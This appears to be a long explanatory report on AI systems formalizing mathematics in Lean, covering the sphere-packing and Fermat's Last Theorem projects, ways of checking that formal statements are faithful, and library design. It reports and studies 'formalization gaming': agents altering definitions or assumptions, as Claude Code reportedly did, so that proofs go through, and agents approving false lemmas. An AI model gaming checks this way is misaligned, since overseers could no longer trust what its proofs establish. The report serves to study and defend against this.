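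By early 2026 the team had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. People had defined a packing, its density and the E8 packing, and had stated the main theorem. They had also formalized much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska used to build the magic function.

Some of the definitions required decisions that the original paper leaves open. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the integrals that define the magic function. The informal definition leaves the paths through the complex plane unspecified, since all the sensible ones give the same value, but a Lean definition has to specify them. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib already had the theorem for moving paths across rectangles.

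Math, Inc. began working with the team in November 2025, and an early version of Gauss proved some of the smaller facts. The company then went quiet, according to Hariharan in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. In February 2026 Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof in five days, starting from the team's Lean code and blueprint. This brought the development to 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000. The team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*.

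One missing piece was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one half of the magic function unchanged and reverses the sign of the other. This requires moving a path that touches the real line, where the functions being integrated are undefined. Gauss proved the result for the specific shapes involved, and the team hopes to generalize it. Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms that was planned in the blueprint but not needed for the main result. The team is still investigating how closely Gauss's proof follows the blueprint's.

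The result disappointed some of the people who had prepared it. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had put two years into the project and that part of it was meant to be a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux conceded that Math, Inc. had not fully considered the consequences. People also disagreed about what the project was for. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries for later work, since nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss's more direct route did not fully serve those aims. They also stress that Gauss used their Lean code and blueprint directly, which in their view shows how much good definitions and detailed proof plans matter to autoformalization.

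### The same problem in 24 dimensions

Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. Poiroux says that Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the research paper. Math, Inc. says that Gauss searched the literature on its own when needed. The code for both cases peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss cut it to about 200,000.

The 24-dimensional formalization is the best evidence from the sphere-packing work that Gauss no longer needed a human blueprint, but it is weaker evidence that Gauss could do without the human Lean code. The team had defined packings and their density for any dimension, so the same definitions cover dimension 24. The two proofs also use similar techniques. Math, Inc. counts the new lines as an extension of the existing development but does not say how much of the eight-dimensional code Gauss reused. Giving Gauss only the eight-dimensional paper and Mathlib would have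 been a cleaner test.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

For his project at Imperial College London, Buzzard promised only to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from results known in the 1980s, because a full proof takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. The project follows a modern proof that Richard Taylor constructed with Buzzard's advice on what would be easy or hard in Lean, according to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*.

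*What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) reviewed the project's progress in April, four months before the machine proof. Buzzard had spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators to define a space of automorphic forms (a broad generalization of modular forms) and prove that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it. Buzzard formalized the proof anyway because he wanted some of the objects in it to be in Mathlib.

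In the talk, Buzzard also considered waiting. He imagined spending the grant on a cruise around the world, coming back in 2028 and formalizing the whole proof in a week with whatever tools then existed. He objected that AI companies had so far chosen theorems whose definitions were either already in Mathlib or easy to write. The full Fermat proof needs many definitions that are neither. Buzzard had asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, by which time he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

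Buzzard therefore set two challenges. One was to formalize Mazur's theorem, which takes a 150-page paper to prove and is used in every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The other was to define a family of moduli spaces, which are geometric objects whose points each represent another geometric object. He could not see a way to formalize all of Fermat by 2029.

Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between August 7 and August 17, 2026. The proof has the same outline as Andrew Wiles's. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, and a theorem of Kenneth Ribet then reduces the form to a type that does not exist. Barry Mazur's work supplies a condition required for the argument.

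According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The opening reduction follows the Imperial blueprint. Claude also adapted 106 files from two human projects, Buzzard's project and flt-regular, which is a finished formalization of the theorem for exponents that are regular primes. Anthropic gives only a combined count for the two. The adapted files make up less than 0.2% of the 60,474 files in the whole development.

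That percentage understates their importance. Some of the adapted code concerns deformation rings and "patching", a technique central to Wiles's argument. The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that flt-regular covers the smaller ones, since the first irregular prime is 37.

Claude did not use most of the Imperial project's plan. After the opening, it followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which relies on hard theorems that the modern route avoids. Claude proved all of these theorems, but only in the special cases the argument requires.

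All of this built on Mathlib, which already had the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms. But Mathlib lacked modular curves, their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, Néron models and much else, so Claude wrote definitions for them. It also proved the part of Mazur's theorem that the argument needs. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish that part, and they finished it that evening. The obstacle that Buzzard had described in April was therefore gone by August, at least for proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

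The eleven-day figure leaves out several earlier attempts. Anthropic reports that these failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Code from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate. The successful run used Prove2Me's shared graph of statements and about six billion output tokens. Buzzard wonders whether it cost more than his £1 million grant.

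### What Buzzard's project still offers

Buzzard compiled Claude's proof and confirmed that it is valid, but he does not think it makes his project redundant. In the post on Xena, he lists two promises to his funder that the machine proof does not fulfil. The first is to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which means getting each one through human review. The second, which he considers perhaps the most important, is to produce an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. Claude formalized an older proof, and Buzzard guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to produce such a document.

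Buzzard also writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He considers the result important because machines may soon formalize new research as it appears and expose arguments that rely on facts "known to the experts".

When Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two developments, Claude described its own as a finished proof and Buzzard's as an unfinished library that people can read, reuse and maintain. It suggested that people could still bring the new definitions into Mathlib by writing their own versions, using Claude's files as a reference. On this view, Claude's proof makes the human project easier but doesn't replace it.

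### What the AI systems kept

| Theorem | Human material available | What the AI system added | Human time beforehand | AI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem, classical error term | Mathlib, code from the 2024 project, a new blueprint in very small steps | Complex analysis and a wider zero-free region | 18 months, for a weaker bound | About 3 weeks |
| Prime gaps of at most 246 | Mathlib, the Kontorovich–Tao library, a blueprint of about 150 pages, one assumed theorem | The sieve and the rest of the proof | — | — |
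| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Mathlib, definitions, main statement, 20,000 lines of Lean, a blueprint | The remaining proofs, about 60,000 lines before the clean-up | Almost 2 years | 5 days |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Mathlib, the research paper, the finished code for dimension 8 | About 120,000 lines | None specific to this case | 2 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Mathlib, the opening of the Imperial blueprint, code adapted in 106 files | About 13 million lines, with 29,500 theorems in the final proof | Under 2 years of a 5-year grant | 11 days, after failed attempts |

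Over the year, the AI systems came to depend less on a project's own blueprint. In 2025 mathematicians had to rewrite the plan whenever Gauss got stuck. By February 2026 Gauss could finish a project from a plan that people had written for one another, and then work from a research paper. In August Claude planned nearly everything after the opening by itself. The prime-gap project is an exception because its blueprint was unusually detailed. This does not prove that AxiomProver needed a detailed plan, since Axiom may have preferred one for other reasons, such as producing a library with a clear structure.

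Dependence on Mathlib did not fall in the same way. Every case used its definitions and theorems, and every final statement uses only notions that were in Mathlib or that people could add in a few lines. Even Claude, which developed far more new theory than the others, built on Mathlib and proved a statement that people had already written there.

The human teams would have lost few proofs by waiting. In the sphere-packing project, five days of machine work replaced work expected to take six months, and the unfinished proof tasks, including the one meant for a student, lost their value. The human-written definitions and main statement survived, and Gauss proved that statement. In the Fermat case, even the human definitions played a small part. That doesn't show that writing definitions early is wasted effort, because bad definitions do unusually little harm in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem.

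### What famous theorems cannot show

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns only whole numbers, addition and powers. Modular curves and Jacobians appear in its proof but not in its statement. If Claude had defined one of them wrongly, either the proof would have failed or Lean would have accepted a valid proof that used an unusual object. Claude also argues in its assessment that its restricted definitions cannot weaken the result, because the proof ends in Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. The run shows that a machine can write definitions good enough to prove a theorem with an elementary statement, but not that they are the definitions a number theorist would want.

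In alignment theory, the new concepts usually appear in the theorem itself. The cost bound for quantilizers is a statement about quantilizers, and it also holds for the faulty "quantilizer" that copies the base distribution. Such a mistake would be harmless if the final theorem were an older, simpler statement that didn't mention quantilizers. Sphere packing is a closer comparison because its main theorem does mention packings and density, but people wrote those definitions and the concepts are easy to picture.

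Claude could also draw on decades of literature. On the fifth day it recalled that the prime 5 needs special care in one step, and used published arguments to reconstruct why this didn't cause a problem. On the eighth day it misremembered a number attached to an algebra used in Ribet's argument, noticed that the number didn't fit a standard formula, and settled the value by counting certain elliptic curves. Even with these resources, agents approved some false statements in review. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a case.

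Someone formalizing a definition from a recent forum post has far fewer ways to notice an error than someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The definition may come with one informal proof, a few examples and no textbook. If a proof fails, the machine may be too weak, the translation may be wrong or the theorem may be false, which nobody seriously had to consider with Fermat.

Changes in mature fields also do less damage to formal work. The bound of 246 on prime gaps is already out of date. Charton, Hong and colleagues, in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, credit Julia Stadlmann with lowering it to 240 and then prove a bound of 212. The new theorem needs a new proof, but only one number in its statement has changed, and the definition of a prime is the same. If researchers replaced the definition of an agent or of a debate protocol, they would have to recheck every formal statement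 that used it.

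## Checking that a formal statement means what was intended

The kernel checks a proof against its formal statement and has no access to the paper that the statement came from. Renaming `quantilizer` throughout the file would not change the result, because the kernel uses only the term's definition. A mistake in a definition or an assumption can therefore leave the proof valid while changing what the theorem is about.

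### Three wrong versions of the cost bound

Each theorem below looks like the cost bound for quantilizers and has a complete proof. The variables are the same as in the original file.

```lean
-- 1. CONTRADICTORY ASSUMPTIONS
theorem bound_1 (hq : 0 < q) (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a)
    (hp1 : ∀ s : Finset A, ∑ a ∈ s, p a = 1) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a * c a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * c a :=
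  absurd (hp1 ∅) (by simp)

-- 2. A COST OF ZERO
noncomputable def cost (_ : A) : ℝ := 0

theorem bound_2 :
    ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a * cost a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * cost a := by
  simp [cost]

-- 3. A "QUANTILIZER" THAT COPIES THE BASE DISTRIBUTION
def quantilizer' (q : ℝ) (p u : A → ℝ) (a : A) : ℝ := p a

theorem bound_3 (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1) (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer' q p u a * c a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * c a :=
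  le_mul_of_one_le_left
    (Finset.sum_nonneg fun a _ => mul_nonneg (hp a) (hc a))
    (one_le_one_div hq hq1)
```

In the first version, `hp1` assumes that the base probabilities in every set of actions add up to 1, when it should assume this only for the set of all actions. The probabilities in the empty set add up to 0, so no distribution satisfies `hp1` and the theorem covers no cases. The same short proof would show that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most minus one million.

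In the second version every action has cost 0, and the bound reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Few people would write such a definition on purpose, but Mathlib's conventions can also introduce an unintended zero. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent was translating the fact that groups of matrices contain the identity matrix. The agent left out the condition that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption but does not contain the identity. Mathlib also gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, so with infinitely many actions, an agent whose expected cost is infinite could appear to have an expected cost of 0.

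The third version copies the base distribution, and it satisfies the bound because its expected cost equals the base distribution's and 1/q is at least 1. In a real file, the faulty definition would be named `quantilizer`. The theorem would then match the intended one letter for letter, apart from the harmless-looking assumption that q is at most 1, and a reader who checked only the theorem would find nothing wrong. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that in early experiments, even with strong agents, a single unfaithful definition deep in the code often undermined every theorem the agents were supposed to formalize.

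*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) introduces the term "formalization gaming" for unfaithful translations that let a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed. The term applies to any translation with this effect, whatever the motive. A mistranslation that makes the proof fail is not gaming, and it does less harm because the failure gives someone a reason to check the translation.

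### How often statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had AI systems translate them into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, of which 131 passed. Three people then graded the 67 failures blind, and a majority judged 54 unfaithful. So at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful. Lean's error messages were part of the reason. Access to them raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the grading.

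Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, each had 83% of the statements accepted when GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Reviews by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only four real errors among the 54 rejected translations and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. However, nobody rechecked the accepted translations, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

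Experts found 21 bad statements among 494 in Paper2Lean's translations of whole research papers, an error rate of about 4%. Human graders found much higher error rates in an earlier system, judging 86.1% of its translations of competition problems correct but only 69.4% of its translations of undergraduate mathematics (*ReForm*, 2025).

People make such mistakes too. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, contained an error. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for faulty ones.

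None of these rates carries over directly to alignment theory. Textbook statements mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, but someone formalizing alignment theory has to write many definitions from scratch. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of one agent's work, found that definitions were the weakest part of that work.

### Back-translation

Theo's faithfulness check includes back-translation, which means turning the Lean code back into prose and comparing that with the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it to audit an AI formalization of a textbook on differential equations. The model that wrote the prose saw only the Lean code, and a model from a different family compared the prose with the textbook. They also had a model compare the code with the textbook directly. Two team members regraded 20 of its verdicts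 and agreed with 18. In the other two, the model had rejected a faithful translation because it misunderstood a Mathlib convention.

Most of the errors they found are easy to see when the statements are written in prose. One definition covered only one of three quantities, several theorems had extra assumptions, and a theorem about matrices of any size had become seven theorems covering only sizes 1 to 7.

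Back-translation fails when the model describes what the code was probably meant to express instead of what it does express. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can hide errors and make a wrong statement look consistent with its source. In the third version above, the name `quantilizer` might lead a model to describe the usual concept. Deleting the comments, as Theo does, would leave that name in place, so replacing names with meaningless ones would also help. For the translation system Herald, the developers' pipeline of back-translation and a language-model judge gave a much higher accuracy than the 67% that *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) found by hand.

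Contradictory assumptions are especially easy to miss, because each one can look reasonable by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version assumes a list ordered by real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Back-translation and every other model-based judge in the paper's comparison accepted the Lean statement.

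A mechanical test caught the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The test would flag `bound_1` but not the other two versions, whose assumptions are consistent. It also requires a finished proof.

Mei and Douglas combined this test with back-translation, direct comparison by a model, and numerical spot checks of formulas. They tried the combined check on 471 statements about special functions, some with planted errors. Of the statements that passed, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own. However, the combined check also wrongly flagged 45% of the correct statements.

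### Sanity-check lemmas

Sanity-check lemmas are facts that should hold if a definition means what its author intended. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers distinguishes between having enough lemmas to be confident of a definition's meaning and having enough to make the definition convenient to use in later proofs. Only the first is relevant to checking that a formal statement means what was intended.

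For any q up to 1, the copy of the base distribution passes both lemmas in the original file, `quantilizer_le` and `quantilizer_sum`, but it fails this one:

```lean
lemma quantilizer_top (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (a : A)
    (h : q ≤ ∑ b, if u a < u b then p b else 0) :
    quantilizer q p u a = 0 := by sorry
```

It states that the agent never takes an action if the better actions have a total base probability of at least q. The three actions from before have base probabilities 0.06, 0.07 and 0.87, ranked from best to worst. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer never takes the worst action, but the copy takes it 87% of the time.

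An agent can satisfy all three lemmas without being a quantilizer. For example, an agent that takes the best action with probability 0.3 and the second-best with probability 0.7 respects the caps, which are 0.6 and 0.7. Its probabilities add up to 1, and it never takes the worst action. But a quantilizer would take the first two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Taylor showed that no rule under the same caps has higher expected utility than the quantilizer, which excludes this agent. For non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, the caps and Taylor's result together determine the quantilizer, except for how it divides probability among actions with equal utility. A theorem that singles out one object is more useful than a long list of separate properties, but a new concept may not have such a theorem yet.

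Lemmas about a definition can't reveal a bad assumption in a theorem. The first wrong version uses the correct quantilizer, so it passes every test above. A worked example would expose the bad assumption, because anyone applying `bound_1` to the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions would have to prove `hp1` for those actions, and couldn't. For each main theorem, a file should therefore contain at least one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

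A suspiciously easy proof is another warning sign. The AI prover Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), that version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the trivial proof appeared. For the quantilizer bound, an easy proof would be weak evidence of a mistake, because the proof of the intended statement is also only a few lines long.

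### Two formalizations proved equivalent

Two people could formalize the same theorem separately and then prove their versions equivalent, but this shows nothing if the theorem already has a proof. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because Mathlib proves both. To show that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second directly. All three wrong versions of the cost bound are equivalent to the right one for the same reason. Better provers make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues asked a language model only for proofs that compile, it proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that meant different things.

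Their own test accepts a proof only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. It accepted none of the 104 pairs with different meanings. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of the 407 pairs with the same meaning.

For a new theory, comparing definitions would be more useful. The claim that two definitions of a quantilizer give the same probability for every q, base distribution, utility function and action is a real theorem with no such shortcut, and it is false if one definition just copies the base distribution. If the two formalizers had treated ties differently, the proof would fail for tied actions and reveal an ambiguity in the source.

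Two formalizations can still share a mistake, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a version that copies an error from the reference will pass their check. An independent formalization, like the one in the natural latents case, is therefore most useful if its writer worked from the informal text without seeing the first version. Two runs of the same model are a weaker check than two people or two models that tend to make different mistakes.

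### Expert reading

Every other check eventually relies on someone who understands the theory and can read Lean. How much that person must read depends far more on the definitions than on the proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized a theory about programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Their results depend on ten definitions of their own and an existing library of mathematical logic, and a separate file restates the ten for readers. These definitions aren't easy to read, since they cover the length of a proof and the encoding of programs as numbers, but a specialist can study ten of them closely.

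Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that formal methods make oversight of AI practical because a person can check the short question and leave the long answer to the kernel. The argument depends on people being good at checking questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations in a random sample. A later check in Lean showed real errors in some rejected translations that most reviewers had judged faithful. One omitted an assumption without which the statement was false.

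Formal statements of new results are harder to check than those of famous ones. Timothy Chow remarks in Rute's discussion that an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version of an arbitrary lemma in a preprint matches the original. Browning and colleagues, who formalized statements from a leading mathematics journal, found that some papers did not make clear which of several standard meanings of "solution" or "Fourier transform" they were using. When they could not tell what a statement meant, they asked its authors.

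### Comparator

Comparator addresses the narrower risk that someone proves a different theorem from the one a reader approved. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes three inputs. A trusted "challenge" file contains the definitions and theorems, usually with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A "solution" file repeats the theorems and supplies proofs. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proofs may use.

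Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the check. It then compares the statement of each listed theorem, together with everything the statement refers to, and looks for forbidden axioms. Finally it runs the solution through the kernel again. If an AI prover had redefined `quantilizer` as the base distribution, Comparator would reject the solution even though the text of the theorem was unchanged. (*FormaTheoria*, a system for building large Lean theories, takes a similar precaution: *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes how it fingerprints every existing statement before an agent starts work and rejects the output if any fingerprint has changed.)

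None of this helps if the mistake is in the challenge file. With any of the three wrong versions as the challenge, Comparator would approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator the "gold standard" for checking proofs, but lists human error in the trusted statement as a remaining risk. The kernel is another. In 2026, people found and fixed flaws in more than one proof checker, including a flaw that worked even against Comparator, according to Lean (2026).

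A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. Comparator then checks the definition's name and type, but not whether it is useful. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver is meant to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer, but could instead fill in the hypothesis itself and prove only that it is equivalent to itself. Similarly, if a challenge left `quantilizer` blank and required only a proof of the cost bound, a function that gives every action probability 0 would pass. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a definition is left blank.

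### Human statements and machine proofs

The proposal on Manifund puts several of these checks together. For the quantilizer bound, its files might look like this:

| File | Contents | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Short article | The definition of a quantilizer and the cost bound in ordinary mathematical language, without proofs or intuitions | The applicant |
| Notes | Any differences from Taylor's original, such as an added rule for ties | The applicant |
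| Target file | The same definitions and theorem in Lean, sanity-check lemmas, and `sorry` in place of nontrivial proofs | The applicant |
| Solution file | The statements from the target file, with proofs | Mostly AI systems |

A reader would compare the article with the target file, look at the sanity checks and run Comparator on the last two files, without reading the solution. The applicant would also leave some definitions blank where the surrounding lemmas determine their meaning well enough. The blank `quantilizer` above shows how important it is to choose those lemmas well.

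The main reason for having a person write the statements is that the applicant has seen Claude Code change definitions to make a proof easier. The applicant considers current systems only slightly adversarial in this respect, but wants people to practice writing statements before more capable systems arrive. A person's mistakes are unlikely to be ones that happen to make the theorem provable, whereas an agent trying to finish a proof tends to make exactly those mistakes, because any change that lets the proof go through counts as success.

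Reviewing and then freezing model-written statements gives some of this protection with less effort. The system in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* has models write the statements and definitions, offers them to people for review, and then freezes them so that nobody can change them during the proof stage without a new review. This prevents unreviewed late changes, but someone reviewing a plausible draft may accept a reading they would not have chosen if they had written the statement themselves.

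The proposal requires statements to be short compared with proofs, which is clearly true of the work on open-source game theory. But writing statements can be slow when Mathlib lacks the basic concepts. Browning and colleagues took ten months to state the main theorems of 50 papers, although they started with the easiest and 36 of the 50 needed no new definitions. Of the 207 papers they considered, they judged that 30 needed definitions that would take a major research project to write.

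### Models as auditors

Models may soon write and check formal statements better than people do, in which case insisting on human authors would make the files worse. The best evidence for this comes from Browning and colleagues, who wrote their 50 statements by hand and had mathematicians with experience in Lean review each one. They then audited the statements with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors, test special cases, and report any easy proof or disproof as a sign of a faulty statement.

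The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations, all of which had passed expert review. In seven other cases, the fault was in the published paper, which had left out a usually trivial assumption without which its theorem was false. The team checked the findings and corrected the statements. By early October, nobody had found another error and AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements.

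This is strong evidence that human-written statements need a machine audit, but weaker evidence that people can leave writing the statements to machines. Nobody knows how many errors the audits missed. The models were checking work that experts had already corrected once, and they had no incentive to make the theorems easier. The papers were also detailed and peer-reviewed, unlike the forum posts that contain some alignment theory.

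A direct test would use results from alignment theory whose authors are still available to settle disputes. People and models would independently write formal statements of the same results. The organizers would then plant errors in some of them, such as contradictory assumptions and definitions that ignore an input, and add statements by models that had been rewarded for finishing proofs. People, models and mixed teams would audit every statement without knowing who wrote it. There would be little reason to keep writing statements by hand if the models missed fewer errors than the people without raising more false alarms, including on concepts that Mathlib lacks and on statements shaped by pressure to finish a proof. The Manifund applicant suggests one part of this test as an optional extra, which is to measure how well people spot malicious formalizations with and without help from AI.

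## What makes a formal library reusable

A definition can mean exactly what its author intended and still be a poor basis for later work. This matters a great deal unless the goal is only to prove one theorem.

### Two definitions of a game

Game theory is a convenient example because theorems about debate often treat debate as a game. Here are two ways to define a game in Lean, each with its own version of a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own.

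```lean
-- Two players, numbered strategies, two tables of payoffs
structure TableGame (m n : ℕ) where
  rowPay : Fin m → Fin n → ℝ
  colPay : Fin m → Fin n → ℝ

def TableGame.IsNash {m n : ℕ} (G : TableGame m n)
    (i : Fin m) (j : Fin n) : Prop :=
  (∀ i', G.rowPay i' j ≤ G.rowPay i j) ∧
  (∀ j', G.colPay i j' ≤ G.colPay i j)

-- Any set I of players, any set S i of strategies for player i
structure Game (I : Type*) (S : I → Type*) where
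  pay : (∀ i, S i) → I → ℝ

def Game.IsNash {I : Type*} {S : I → Type*} [DecidableEq I]
    (G : Game I S) (s : ∀ i, S i) : Prop :=
  ∀ i (t : S i), G.pay (Function.update s i t) i ≤ G.pay s i
```

`Fin m` stands for the numbers from 0 to m − 1. `Function.update s i t` changes player i's strategy in `s` to `t` and leaves the other players' strategies unchanged.

For two players with finitely many strategies, both definitions describe the same games and the same equilibria, so both would pass a check of their meaning. But `TableGame` makes later proofs longer. For example, if every player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, then these strategies form an equilibrium. A single argument about an arbitrary player proves this with `Game`, but `TableGame` requires the argument twice, once for rows and once for columns. The same is true of almost every later argument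 about what a player would do.

Now suppose the prisoner's dilemma is played twice. A strategy consists of a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, so each player has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies. `Game` can use these strategies as they are. `TableGame` accepts only numbers, so someone has to number the strategies from 0 to 31, and any proof about "cooperate, then copy the opponent" must first decode that strategy's number. A debate with the judge as a third player doesn't fit `TableGame` at all.

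`Game` is clumsier than `TableGame` for a small two-by-two example, so a good library would add a function that builds a `Game` from two tables and a lemma that its equilibria are the ones `TableGame` would give. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for computational economics, recommends making the general object easy to state and adding further structure only where a theorem uses it. For instance, `Game` does not require finitely many strategies. Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria would assume finiteness separately, and the result about dominant strategies would hold for infinite games too.

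The quantilizer file would not do well by these standards. It covers only finite sets of actions, and it represents a distribution as a bare function to the real numbers, although Mathlib has its own types for probability distributions. Someone who wanted to cover continuous sets of actions would have to start again.

### Interfaces and upkeep

A small interface limits how much has to be reproved when a definition changes. If every file about quantilizers relies only on `quantilizer_le`, `quantilizer_sum` and `quantilizer_top`, someone who changes the rule for ties has to reprove only those three lemmas. If the files unfold the definition instead, any of their proofs may break.

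Duplicate definitions make a library harder to reuse because Lean doesn't automatically apply a theorem about one object to a copy with another name. Someone has to prove the two are the same and then convert between them wherever a proof uses both.

Even a well-designed library needs upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mathlib's maintainers use a deprecation system for changes that would break other people's code, and programs called linters that warn contributors about common mistakes. They also redesign parts of the library to make it compile faster. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counts 53 reviewers, 26 of whom can accept contributions. Mathlib is kept as a single library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other.

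### An expert review of an agent's code

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent tested how close an AI agent could come to library quality. In spring 2026, they had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. Roughly, the theorem is that certain algebraic invariants of a space, its cohomology groups, are zero above the space's dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only definitions from Mathlib, and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days.

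One of the two, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a contribution to a library. They turned the review into a checklist, and agents spent about two weeks working through it and shortening the code. The same expert then reviewed the new version.

| Part of the code | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Dozens of overly specific and often unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |
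| Theorem statements | Only as general as this one proof required | Agents made every requested change but found no other useful ones |
| Interfaces | Proofs kept unfolding definitions | Later files cleaner, interface bloated |
| Proofs | Long and hard to read | Better, but uneven |
| File organization | Confusing | Fixed |

The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the expert judged 61 of them poor. The exception was the inclusion of a closed set in a space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open sets, with an interface, and the agent probably copied that.

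One of the 61 definitions named the statement "n is less than the dimension of the space", which is just as easy to write out. Such a name does harm because Lean's simplification tactic relies on the form of an expression and can miss an inequality hidden behind a name. Another definition covered only finitely generated subsheaves of abelian groups, which was all the proof needed, but the same construction makes sense for rings. Anyone who needed it for rings would have to define the general version and carry every theorem across, which Ilin and Nugent say can be harder than starting from scratch.

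The agents did much better when a request was specific. Several theorems assumed a special kind of short exact sequence (a standard way of linking three algebraic objects) although any short exact sequence would do, and the agents easily generalized them. Elsewhere, the original agent had set out to prove that x = y but settled for "if x = 0 then y = 0", which was all the rest of the proof needed. The agents fixed this too, even where it meant rewriting a lot of code. When the review also asked them to find similar improvements on their own, they made only a few artificial changes.

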